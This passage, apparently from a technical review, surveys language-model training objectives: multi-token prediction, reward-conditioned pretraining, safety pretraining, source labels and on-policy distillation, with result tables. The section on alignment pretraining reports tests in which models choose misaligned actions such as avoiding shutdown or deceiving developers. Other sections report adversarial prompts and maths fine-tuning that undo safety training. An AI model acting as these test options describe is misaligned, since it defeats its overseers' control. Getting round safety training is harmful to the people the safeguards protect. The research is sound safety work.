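Adding more heads quickly increases the number of parameters. In *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (2025), each extra linear head adds 65 million parameters to a 1.3-billion-parameter model. At that rate, predicting 100 tokens ahead would add about 6.4 billion parameters, roughly five times the size of the original model. The paper also tries turning some of the model's existing layers into heads, which adds no parameters but leaves fewer layers for everything else.

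Separate heads also don't model how the later tokens depend on each other. If a text continues with "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" half the time, the best separate predictions are 50% each for "New" and "Los", then 50% each for "York" and "Angeles". Drawing from the two heads independently would produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. These mismatched pairs don't appear in the generated text if only the main head is used to generate tokens, but the extra heads still learn nothing about which later tokens belong together.

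DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, addresses this by predicting the later tokens in sequence. Each extra module also receives the real token just before the one it predicts. This follows the chain rule but brings back some teacher forcing, so on a star graph the extra module could again look up the next node from the one before it. DeepSeek-V3 predicted only one additional token.

Several other methods change the extra prediction further:

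- Ahn, Lamb and Langford (2025), in *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens*, add a loss on the joint probability of the next several tokens, all predicted from a single internal state of the model. A good joint prediction would rule out "Los York".
- Another method predicts the relative order in which upcoming tokens will appear. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes this as an easier task than naming each token, and it needs only one extra head.
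- Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025), in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, insert special tokens into the training text, each of which predicts a token a randomly chosen distance ahead. The ordinary tokens cannot see the special ones, so the next-token task stays the same.
- Trelawney, a 2025 method by Thankaraj and colleagues, puts information from later in a text into an earlier position in the training data, and then uses the ordinary loss.

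Like reversing the path on the star graph, Trelawney gives the model information about where the text is going before it has to write the steps. That helps when some order of the tokens makes the task easy. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* that some tasks have no such order. In one of their tasks, the model has to name three nodes that are all linked to one another, and starting with a different node doesn't make this easier.

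### Predicting a summary of the rest of the text

Mahajan and colleagues have the model predict a single summary of the later tokens instead of each one separately. In their simpler version, the model predicts which tokens will appear in a window of upcoming text, but not where. In the earlier example, it would have to predict at the start that 31 and 40 will both appear, so copying one link at a time would not be enough. This version solved both star graphs on which multi-token prediction had failed.

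Predicting every upcoming token works less well when much of the upcoming text is unrelated to the current passage. In another task, each training sequence contained several independent groups of nodes. The method sped up learning when there were few groups, but it gave no benefit when there were more than six.

The second version therefore learns what to put in the summary. The researchers train another language model on reversed text, so it predicts each token from the ones that follow. Its internal state at any point summarises the later text in a form useful for predicting the current token. The main model then learns to predict that internal state from the earlier text. This sped up learning for every number of groups the researchers tried.

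They also trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The multi-token and DeepSeek-style models each predicted one extra token.

| Test | Next token only | Multi-token | DeepSeek-style | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 61.7 | 76.6 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.4 | 70.5 |
| Harder maths (MATH) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.5 | 35.1 |
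| Short programs (MBPP) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| Short programs (HumanEval+) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 52.6 | 54.1 |

The maths and programming scores are the percentage of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, so they measure something close to coverage. The learned summary has the best overall results, but its gains over ordinary training are uneven. It scored about 6 points higher on one programming test and slightly lower on word problems, and the difference on harder maths was within measurement error.

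At 3 billion parameters, the DeepSeek-style model did better than the model trained to predict a learned summary on four of the six tests (the sixth is a harder set of science questions). The learned-summary model did better on the other two, both maths tests, though on MATH it only matched ordinary training.

The comparison also favours the summary method because that method used roughly twice the computation. Its reversed model was as large as the main one and trained for as long. Mahajan and colleagues argue that the extra computation is reasonable because developers are running short of text faster than computing power. But they did not compare their model with a next-token model given the same extra computation, which might also have improved.

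*LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second model. It adds a small network, with at most 1% more parameters, that predicts the main model's own internal state a few tokens later. The paper compares this with the other methods in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. In LAMBADA, shown in the table below, the model has to predict the last word of a short passage from a story. In Countdown, it has to combine given numbers to reach a target.

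| Training | LAMBADA | Average over 22 general tests | Countdown, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 43.6 | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| Multi-token (Meta's design) | 42.1 | 39.3 | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-style | 35.7 | 35.8 | 55.4 |
| Learned summary | 44.4 | 40.3 | 34.9 |
| Own internal state (LightMTP) | 43.2 | 40.3 | 56.1 |

Most of the methods raised the Countdown score by around 10 points, but none improved the general average. The multi-token and DeepSeek-style models did worse on the general tests even though they had trained on 12% to 14% more text. The learned summary's low Countdown score may be weak evidence against the method, because accuracy became unstable late in training in two of its three runs.

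### Open-ended tasks and variety

The star graph has one right answer, but a writer usually wants many different good texts. Nagarajan and colleagues designed four small tasks for this case. In one of them, the model learns a set of family links and then has to write two siblings followed by their parent. The easiest way to produce a new example is to choose the parent first, even though the parent comes last. (A pun works similarly, since its writer usually has the punchline before the setup.)

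With next-token training, the model can look up the shared parent once both siblings are in the context, so it doesn't learn to choose the parent in advance. Instead, it has to learn which siblings go together pair by pair. With 100 parents and 50 children each, there are 5,000 parent-child links but about 250,000 ordered pairs of siblings, so the model needs far more data.

The researchers scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, scored nearly five times as high on two of the four tasks when they fine-tuned it with a mixture of ordinary and teacherless training instead of ordinary training alone. It also scored higher on the other two. With ordinary training, most of its failures were copies of training examples.

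For much smaller models, with about 90 million parameters, teacherless training brought little or no gain. Diffusion models of that size scored up to five times as high as next-token models. A diffusion model starts with every token hidden and fills in the whole text over several passes, so it does not have to fix the first token before predicting the last.

These outputs were only a few tokens or links long. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink as training data grows, and report that every method's outputs were still far from varied enough on some tasks. They also tested summaries of news articles, drawing five per article, and used Self-BLEU to compare them. For the larger GPT-2 models, adding teacherless training gave slightly more varied summaries of the same quality on one dataset. This gain in variety did not always appear on a second dataset and did not appear in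 smaller models, but summary quality improved consistently.

### Planning, denser training or faster generation

Teoh lists DeepSeek-V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the recent models trained with multi-token prediction. Their developers may have adopted it because the extra heads make generation faster, so its use is not evidence that they found it improved long texts. In speculative decoding, the extra heads draft several tokens, and the main model checks them in one pass and keeps those that agree with its own predictions. In Teoh's tests, this made a 1.2-billion-parameter model about 1.7 times as fast. The procedure preserves the main head's probabilities, so it does not change the quality of the text. *AdaMTP* (2026) notes that developers commonly add the heads to a model that has already finished its main training, at a fraction of the cost.

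Another explanation is that the extra predictions give the model more to learn from each passage. *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* describes the methods as ways to increase the information in each training update. If this were the full explanation, we would expect next-token predictions to improve too, but at small sizes they get worse. Teoh trained models of four sizes, from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on the same 31.5 billion tokens, and multi-token prediction made perplexity worse at every size. For the largest model, perplexity rose from 10.57 to 10.89, a loss increase of about 0.03 nats per token.

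Teoh attributes the damage to noise. Suppose an extra head gives "yes" a probability of 60% two tokens in advance. The main head, which also receives the intervening tokens, later gives it 70%, and the actual token is "no". Raising the extra head's estimate towards 70% would improve it, but the ordinary loss pushes it towards zero. These errors average out over many examples, but they make each update less reliable. In Teoh's models, this noise made up about 80% of the multi-token signal reaching the shared layers.

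Removing it, so that the extra heads learn from the main head's later prediction, lowered the largest model's perplexity to 10.74. After fine-tuning on Python code, that model solved 43.9% of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test, at least once in 64 attempts. Standard multi-token training reached 40.9%, five problems fewer, and next-token training reached 39.0%. Some of the benefit of these methods may therefore depend on how clean the signal is, as well as how far ahead the model has to predict.

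The results on puzzles are harder to explain without planning. Huang and colleagues built a tree in which every node along the path branches, so the model cannot find the next node by copying the only available link. On this tree, next-token training improved with more data and larger models, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially when data or model size was limited. On a logic puzzle that requires choosing true or false for several variables, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with seven-token prediction. Accuracy on Countdown rose much less in their tests, from 60.3% to 64.9%.

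Czinczoll and colleagues looked at where Countdown attempts went wrong. Models trained to predict further ahead more often chose a first equation from which the target was still reachable, even though they were no better, and in some cases worse, at predicting the next token. A general gain in learning would not produce that pattern, so these models seem to have learned something specific about looking ahead.

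For the larger models in Mahajan and colleagues' study, the cause is less clear. Predicting one extra token raised a programming score by 6 points but lowered the score on maths word problems by 4, although both tasks seem to require planning. Predicting a token chosen at random from the next 32 lowered every score, and the science score fell from 73.6% to 56.4%. Many distant tokens cannot be predicted from the current context, and trying to do so may take capacity away from predictions the model could get right.

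*Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) reports that ordinary next-token models already hold some information about later tokens. So the extra loss may partly strengthen something the model was learning anyway, which would leave less room for improvement in large models.

### How little of the evidence comes from long prose

Almost none of these results concern long prose. The 8-billion-parameter models answered science questions, solved maths problems and wrote short programs. LAMBADA tests whether a model can use a whole passage to predict a single word. Teoh generated 512-token continuations of texts including Wikipedia articles and books, but only to measure generation speed.

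One exception is *Future Token Prediction*, in which Walker (2024) trained models to represent upcoming text at each token. He reports that their generated text stayed on topic better than text from ordinary models with the same next-token perplexity. Because the perplexities matched, the difference cannot come from one model being a better next-token predictor. But a text can stay on topic and still contradict itself, and the result does not show whether the text was factually accurate.

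The puzzle results give some reason to expect that predicting further ahead improves planning over a few dozen tokens. None of these experiments measured whether it reduced contradictions, repetition or the upward drift in entropy across a 2,000-token report.

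## Changing which texts the loss counts and how they are labelled

The losses in the last two sections treat all training texts alike, so they train a model to reproduce the false claims and insults in its corpus along with everything else. If a trainer wants the generated texts to have a property that only some of the training texts have, the loss needs to distinguish those texts from the rest.

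Changing which texts the loss counts, or how they are labelled, requires a scorer, a program that gives each passage a reward R, which is a higher number for better passages. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using this reward from the start of training. In the table, p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, and a passage is good if its reward is above a threshold.

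| Method | Loss on a token in a good passage | Loss on a token in a bad passage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | −log p | −log p |
| Filtering | −log p | none (removed from the corpus) |
| Control tokens | −log p, after the label "good" | −log p, after the label "bad" |
| Unlikelihood | −log p | −α log(1 − p) |
| Reward-weighted regression | −exp(R/β) × log p | the same formula, with a lower R |
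| Advantage-weighted regression | −exp((R − V)/β) × log p | the same formula, with a lower R |

### How the five methods differ

Korbak and colleagues filtered whole documents by their average reward. A long document with one vicious sentence could therefore pass the filter, and rejecting a document also removed its harmless sentences. To keep the number of training tokens the same, they trained the model on the remaining documents more than once.

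With control tokens, the trainer keeps all the texts and puts a label before each sentence or line of code. The model learns to predict the text that follows each label, and the user generates text by starting with the label "good". If the labels applied to whole documents, an ideal model would then write from exactly the distribution that filtering aims for. But a real model also learns grammar, facts and arguments from the bad texts, which filtering would remove.

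Unlikelihood training, described earlier as a penalty on repetition, here penalises every token in a bad passage, even though most words in a rude sentence are harmless. Suppose that, after some context, 60% of cases are polite sentences that continue with "you", 20% are rude sentences that continue with "you", and 20% are polite sentences that continue with a different word. "You" comes next in 75% of the polite sentences, but with α = 1 the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 60%, so the penalty teaches the model too low a probability for a harmless word.

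Reward-weighted regression multiplies the loss on each passage by exp(R/β), where R is the passage's reward and a larger β makes the reward matter less. At the optimum, the model gives each passage a probability proportional to its probability in human text times this weight. In the toxicity task, R ran from −1 to 0 and β was 1, so even a completely toxic sentence had a weight of 0.37. If 5% of human sentences are toxic, this weighting lowers the share only to about 1.9%. The weighting was weaker still in the personal-information task. One email address in a 100-character sentence gives an R of −0.01, and with β = 10 the weight is 0.999, so the loss is almost unchanged. Korbak and colleagues chose these settings after a search, so stronger weighting presumably did more harm than good.

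Advantage-weighted regression concentrates the penalty on the word where a sentence turns bad. It does this by subtracting V, the model's running estimate of R, which the model learns through an additional squared-error term. Suppose β is 1 and V is −0.05 just before an insult and close to −1 just after it. The insult then has a weight of 0.39, but the rest of the sentence has a weight of about 1 because V already predicts its low reward.

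### The experiment by Korbak and colleagues

The researchers used the design of the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, and trained each model on 3.32 billion tokens. They had three tasks, each with an automatic scorer:

- toxicity, where a classifier estimated the probability that a sentence was rude or disrespectful;
- personal information, where a detector counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details per character;
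- code style, where a checker counted violations of PEP8, the style guide for the programming language Python, per character.

For each model they drew 4,096 samples of 10 to 128 tokens, which is a paragraph at most. They scored the samples with the same scorer they had used on the training data, so a model could have improved its score partly by learning what the scorer fails to detect.

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary log loss and 0.0011 with control tokens, about 13 times lower. Control tokens gave the best scores for toxicity and personal information, and filtering gave the best score for code style. With both methods, the scores were still falling when training ended. The two regression methods did only slightly better than log loss, as expected from their weak weights. Unlikelihood training helped a lot with toxicity but little with personal information and code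 style.

To see whether each method harmed language understanding, Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-information models on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The table gives average scores.

| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log loss | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Control tokens | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
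| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Another possible cause of the regression methods' low scores in the toxicity task is their batch size, which was 16 times that of the other methods. As a result, their models received only a sixteenth as many updates on the same amount of text.

Filtering looked worse when measured by KL divergence from the text of GPT-3, a much larger model, with the highest divergence of all the methods for personal information and code style. Control tokens were weakest at programming. On HumanEval, where models write short programs, every method did worse than log loss, and only filtering matched it when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Control tokens also made the samples a little less varied but did not cause loops.

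The researchers then had another model, InstructGPT, write prompts to draw out bad text over ten rounds, building on the most successful prompts so far. Control tokens and filtering resisted these prompts best overall, and on toxicity and personal information the control-token models scored up to ten times lower than the log loss models. Unlikelihood training gave the most resistant model for toxicity but the least resistant for personal information. Scores rose with each round under every method.

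Developers more commonly pretrain with log loss and bring in preferences afterwards, so Korbak and colleagues also tested switching from log loss to control tokens for either the last half or the last tenth of the training tokens. For personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with control tokens throughout training and 0.0018 with control tokens in the last half. A third score, 0.0023, apparently belongs to the model that used them in the last tenth. Under adversarial prompts, the model trained with control tokens throughout took ten rounds to reach the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

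Even a tenth of the training budget is far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning, so the test was generous to fine-tuning in that respect. The test is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, which the researchers also tried but left out because their version was not competitive with supervised fine-tuning.

### Why removing bad text can backfire

Filtering and control tokens aim at similar texts, so much of the difference between them probably comes from the bad text that control tokens keep. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (*Safety Pretraining*, 2025) found stronger evidence for this in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harm, changed the pretraining data step by step, and gave each model the usual instruction and safety tuning. They then fine-tuned each model on school maths problems, which can undo safety training even though the problems are harmless.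 The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus educational texts on why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |
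| The same, plus harmfulness tags | about 8% |

Training on only the safest text made the model worse. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model trained without harmful text does not learn how to respond to it.

The researchers inserted the harmfulness tag at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of their length, and never in safe ones. Unlike Korbak and colleagues' labels, the tag serves mainly to detect harmful text. During generation, a search program keeps several candidate continuations, checks the probability the model assigns to the tag coming next after each one, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. The last row of the table therefore reflects changes to both the training data and the way the text is generated.

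Before the maths fine-tuning, all the models refused almost every harmful request, so a test at that stage would have shown no benefit from the new pretraining data. Fine-tuning on maths problems nearly quadrupled the success rate of harmful requests against the ordinary model but barely raised it against the safety-pretrained ones. The tags had to be present in pretraining for their effect to last. When the researchers added them only during instruction tuning, the success rate after the maths fine-tuning was about 30%.

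In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of data but varied when they added them. Each model trained on 600 billion tokens, beginning with safe text only. They added the rewritten texts, refusals and tags from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Before any instruction tuning, the models that got this data after 20% or 60% were the safest under ordinary sampling, and the model that never got it was the least safe. With the tag-based search, adding the data from the start worked best. Average scores on seven ability tests ranged only from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that got the data from the start scored highest. The reported error margins cover repeated sampling from the same models, not repeated pretraining, so the difference between starting at 20% and at 60% may be due to chance.

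Training on bad text may also help a model represent a fault separately from other things, making the fault easier to remove later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, which made up between 0% and 25% of the data. More 4chan text made the base models more toxic. But when Li and colleagues steered the models away from toxicity by shifting their internal activity during generation, those trained on some 4chan text became less toxic than those trained on none. Beyond a certain share of 4chan text, toxicity rose again. The method helps only if someone applies the correction, so a developer who releases the base model without it would do better to leave the posts out.

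### Labels for sources

Toxicity and code style suit these methods because a program can score them with little compute. No such program can check every factual claim in a corpus of trillions of tokens, but labelling each document with its source is a practical substitute.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces this line of work to CTRL, a 2019 model trained with codes, such as the source domain, before each document. A user could then choose the kind of text by supplying a code. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) cites a study in which tags for a source's reliability helped models prioritize high-quality information during fine-tuning. It also notes that the effect of training with labels but generating without them, as most users would, was unclear.

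A source label can teach the model to prefer claims from encyclopedias over claims from forums, but it does not supply missing facts. By the earlier argument about birthdays, a model trained only on sentences labelled "encyclopedia" would still have to guess a birthday that was not in its corpus.

### Texts about how AI systems behave

A trainer can also leave the loss and the labels alone and add texts that show the wanted behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added texts showing the behaviour they wanted from AI systems. They were concerned that a model trained on many stories and articles about deceptive or power-seeking AI might learn to expect such behaviour from an AI assistant. A prompt beginning "You are an AI assistant" would then work rather like a control token for deception or power-seeking.

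The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were pretrained on 550 billion tokens. Two of them were also trained on synthetic texts (about 1% of the total), such as news articles, research papers and stories in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice. Each of the 4,174 test questions described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned (for example, avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers). The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

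| Pretraining data | Questions with matching synthetic texts | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Texts about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Texts about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic texts closely followed the questions in the first column, with about 2,800 texts on each side of every question. The second column is therefore better evidence that the models learned something general, although the same AI model wrote both sets of questions from similar sources.

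Filtering reduced misbehaviour in this study but made Maini and colleagues' models easier to misuse. The two studies measured different things. A model must recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so filtering out harmful texts can weaken refusal, whereas a model trained on few examples of misbehaving AI is less likely to predict that an AI will misbehave. In both studies, adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones.

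The effect persisted after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same instruction and preference training, which included safety examples. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added texts about aligned AI. Adding the texts only in a short final stage of pretraining gave most of the benefit. In another comparison after the same instruction and preference training, the rate was 13.2% when the texts were present throughout pretraining and 15.2% when they appeared only in a final billion tokens, half of them synthetic.

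Surprisingly, the model whose earlier training included extra texts about misaligned AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary model after this training. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may target a behaviour more easily if the model was exposed to it early, which fits the results with 4chan posts.

The added texts about aligned AI lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, and they did not protect models from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning on unsafe examples. Choosing between two written options is a very short task, and a model that picks the aligned action every time could still act differently 3,000 tokens into a piece of work.

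### What a document label promises

Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), treats alignment as Bayesian inference, in which a trainer updates a model's distribution of texts on evidence about what people prefer. For a label on a whole document, Bayes' rule gives the probability an ideal model would assign to each token:

P(token | text so far, good) = P(token | text so far) × P(good | text so far and token) / P(good | text so far).

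The second-to-last term is the chance that the finished document will be good once the token is added, and the last term is that chance before it is added. If a claim would cut the chance from 90% to 45%, the label halves the claim's probability. So in principle, a document label accounts for a token's effect on the quality of the finished text, however long the text is.

In practice, training needs enough documents that qualify for the label. In the earlier calculation, fewer than 1% of 10,000-token texts were free of fabrications, so a strict label for accuracy would apply to very few long documents. A looser label would apply to more documents but allow more errors. The formula also does not define how a generated text should continue once it contains a fault that rules out the label. No training document labelled "good" contains such a fault, so training does not determine how the model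 will continue.

### What a sentence label promises

Labelling sentences provides many more examples than labelling documents, and Korbak and colleagues found that labels on sentences or lines worked substantially better than labels on documents. But a sentence's label covers only that sentence. Although 99% of sentences had a label during training, in the toxicity and personal-information tests the researchers supplied "good" only once, at the start, and blocked the model from writing any more labels, so it had to continue without one from the second sentence on.

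*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the probability of the next token when the text has no label. This probability is an average over all possible labels, each weighted by how likely it seems from the text so far. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can therefore shift the model into writing more of the same. In a long generated text, the model has written most of the context itself, so one bad sentence makes another more likely.

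Suppose that a clean sentence is followed by a toxic one 1% of the time, and a toxic sentence is followed by another toxic one 40% of the time. Without labels, about 1.6% of sentences are toxic in the long run. If a label makes the first sentence clean and has no direct effect after that, the chance of a toxic sentence is 1.0% for the second sentence, 1.4% for the third and 1.6% by the fifth. A text of 400 sentences, or roughly 10,000 tokens, would contain about 6.5 toxic sentences with or without the label.

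The effect of the real labels seems to have lasted longer than in the example, where the average over five sentences falls by only a third. Korbak and colleagues measured a 13-fold drop over samples of up to 128 tokens, so unless most of their samples were only a sentence or two long, the label must have influenced later sentences too. The experiment does not show whether it would still do so after 2,000 tokens.

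One remedy is to repeat the label throughout the text. In the code-style task, Korbak and colleagues let the model write "good" before each new line, blocked "bad", and deleted the labels afterwards. Repetition keeps the label close to the text being generated, but even a low failure rate per sentence can affect many long texts. If repeated labels cut the rate of toxic sentences tenfold, to 0.16%, and the sentences were independent, about half of all 400-sentence texts would still contain one. A scorer that reads one sentence at a time also cannot label a contradiction with something 3,000 tokens earlier.

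Context can also weaken the effect of a label that is present. The most damaging prompt found against the control-token model for personal information was a list of five email addresses. The model's responses to it scored 0.058, worse than the log loss model's 0.036 on the most damaging prompt found for that model. People seldom follow five email addresses with a sentence that contains no personal information, so the control-token model had few examples of that combination.

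### A separate channel for labels

Castillo and colleagues changed both the model and the training data so that labels would influence the output more than context does. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate network that reads the labels. The part that writes the text can use this network's contents but cannot alter them. The 844 labels cover a wide range of topics and styles, and they describe the upcoming segment of about 256 tokens. The researchers also spliced segments together in the training data, so the preceding text was often a poor guide to what came next and the model had to rely on the labels. For a long text, this splicing seems at least as important as the separate network, because it supplies examples in which the context and the label disagree.

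During generation, the model predicts labels for each new segment, and a user can shift them towards a chosen concept each time. The most recent label is therefore never more than one segment back.

To test this, the researchers steered models towards a concept and let an attacker add text to the prompt to remove the concept. Against prompts that another language model wrote and refined, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its score for expressing the concept, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, steered by an ordinary instruction, kept 26%. A fairer comparison is Pythia-2.8B fine-tuned on the same steered conversations, which kept 85%. The gap was wider against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which removed 2 of 37 concepts from Mancelle-3B and 21 of 47 from the fine-tuned Pythia.

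These results come from short replies, and the concepts were things to mention or ways to write, so we can infer little from them about accuracy. The method also takes a lot of computing. Labelling used 5% to 10% of the computing budget even though the researchers reused the same 54 billion tokens of text for nearly ten passes. They estimate that labelling text read only once would take about half as much computing as the pretraining run itself. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, against 38.6% for the Pythia model, and the researchers attribute the lower score to the repeated data.

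Maini and colleagues' search avoids fading by rechecking the probability of the harmfulness tag at every token. But it always keeps half of the candidates, so if all of them are harmful, it still continues a harmful one.

None of these studies reports in its main results how well a label works at different positions in a text. A researcher could measure this with the existing scorers by generating texts of several thousand tokens, with the label given once, repeated before every sentence, or left out, and scoring each stretch separately.

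## Training on whole continuations, including the model's own

Filtering, labelling and adding texts all keep teacher forcing. Training the model on its own writing instead requires a new prediction target, since no human text continues what the model wrote.

### Scheduled sampling

An early method put some of the model's own tokens in the context but kept the human text as the target. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) kept each real token of a training text in the context with probability ε, and otherwise replaced it with a token sampled from the model's predictions. They started with ε near 1, which is close to ordinary teacher forcing, and lowered it during training, because an untrained model would fill the context with random words.

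On image captions, the method raised the BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.6, and the researchers used it in the system that won a 2015 captioning contest. Part of the gain came from noise in the context, since replacing real words with random ones raised the score to 29.2. A model that always trained on its own words scored only 11.2.

The target no longer fits the altered context. If the human text is "So long and thanks for all the fish" and the program replaces "all" with "your", the model is trained to predict "the" after "thanks for your", which makes it more likely to generate "your the".

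In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) showed with two-token texts that this flaw remains even with unlimited data. Suppose people write "good morning" half the time and "happy birthday" the other half, and ε is 0.5. When the model supplies the first word, that word is unrelated to the human second word, so "morning" and "birthday" are equally likely targets. The optimal probability of "morning" after "good" is therefore 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%. A model that reached this optimum would write "good birthday" or "happy morning" in a quarter of its texts. As ε approaches zero, the best model ignores the earlier words and learns only which tokens are common at each position. Huszár suspected that the captioning system did well because its training stopped before reaching the optimum.

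He argued that reverse KL is a better goal for realistic text, but computing it requires knowing how probable each text is in human writing, which nobody knows. He proposed adversarial training instead, which trains a second network to distinguish generated text from human text and trains the model to produce text that the second network mistakes for human. *Professor Forcing* (2016) applied a related idea to recurrent networks, which also required training a second network. A simpler option now is to use a strong language model's next-token probabilities, which it can give after any text, including a weaker model's mistakes.

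### On-policy distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a "teacher", which is usually larger or better trained. Ordinary distillation uses texts the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation uses texts the student wrote. A 2025 guide from an AI company, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, gives the procedure:

1. The student writes a continuation of a prompt.
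2. The teacher reads it in one pass and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token receives the reward log q − log p, where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's.
4. An update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

If the student writes "thanks for your the", the teacher might give "your" a probability of 0.20 where the student gave it 0.15, for a reward of +0.29. It might give "the" a probability of 0.0001 where the student gave it 0.02, for a reward of −5.3. Distillation therefore trains the student not to write "the" here, whereas scheduled sampling would have trained it to do so.

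The loss is the average of log p − log q over the student's own text. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* that the sum over all positions equals the reverse KL divergence between the two models' distributions of whole texts. Scoring only the token the student wrote gives a noisy estimate of that divergence. Comparing the whole vocabulary at each position is more precise but takes far more memory. A 10,000-token text with a vocabulary of 100,000 requires a billion teacher probabilities. A common compromise, used in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), is to compare only the student's 16 most likely tokens at each position, which requires 160,000 teacher probabilities for the same text.

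In practice, the update is simpler than the whole-text loss because it treats the student's text as fixed and changes only the predictions along it (*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). A teacher might begin a difficult proof because it can finish it. The student then gets a good score for beginning the same proof, even if it always fails later. Crediting tokens with later rewards would correct this, but it would also give the student an incentive to steer towards text on which it scores well. Thinking Machines Lab tried it and found no improvement. The barrier that Rohatgi and colleagues proved for per-token losses also applies to this kind of training in the worst case.

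The guide also gives an example of a wrong answer that the teacher's score misses. A small student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher gave low scores to the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but it did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was predictable from the preceding text. The method can therefore teach a student to avoid a mistake without teaching it how to recover after making one.

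### Cost and results of distillation

Distillation takes much less computation than reinforcement learning on maths problems, because a teacher gives feedback on every token while reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer. Thinking Machines Lab cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, who started from a model that solved 55.0% of problems on AIME 2024, a maths contest. They reached 67.6% with reinforcement learning in 17,920 GPU hours, and 74.4% with on-policy distillation in 1,800 GPU hours. In its replication, the company raised another model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. It estimates that fine-tuning on more teacher-written answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, but this relies on extrapolating from 400,000 prompts to 2 million.

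Those experiments started from prompts and questions, whereas Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Passive Imitation*, used raw pretraining text. This makes their method a more direct replacement for next-token training. They chose about 435,000 positions in mathematical web pages. At each position, a 1.7-billion-parameter student received up to 1,024 tokens of context and wrote up to 512 tokens, which a teacher scored. The table shows results on 500 maths problems, with 16 attempts at each.

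| Model | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 18.5 | 76.6 |
| After next-token training | 1.5 | 18.2 |
| After distillation from a 4-billion-parameter teacher | 30.5 | 82.8 |
| That teacher | 21.3 | 84.8 |

The collapse after next-token training is poor evidence against log loss, because that run used a learning rate ten times higher. The student trained with reverse KL overtook its teacher on average accuracy but not on the number of problems solved at least once. Reverse KL could produce this pattern because, as *Muted Distillation* (2026) notes, it does not penalise a student for dropping alternatives that the teacher would use. Alternatively, the student may just have learned to put its answers in the format the scoring program required.

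*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* points out that the source of the context and the direction of the KL divergence are separate choices, although the usual methods tie them together. A trainer who wants variety could therefore use forward KL on the student's own text, which would penalise the student for dropping the teacher's alternatives.

### Choosing a teacher

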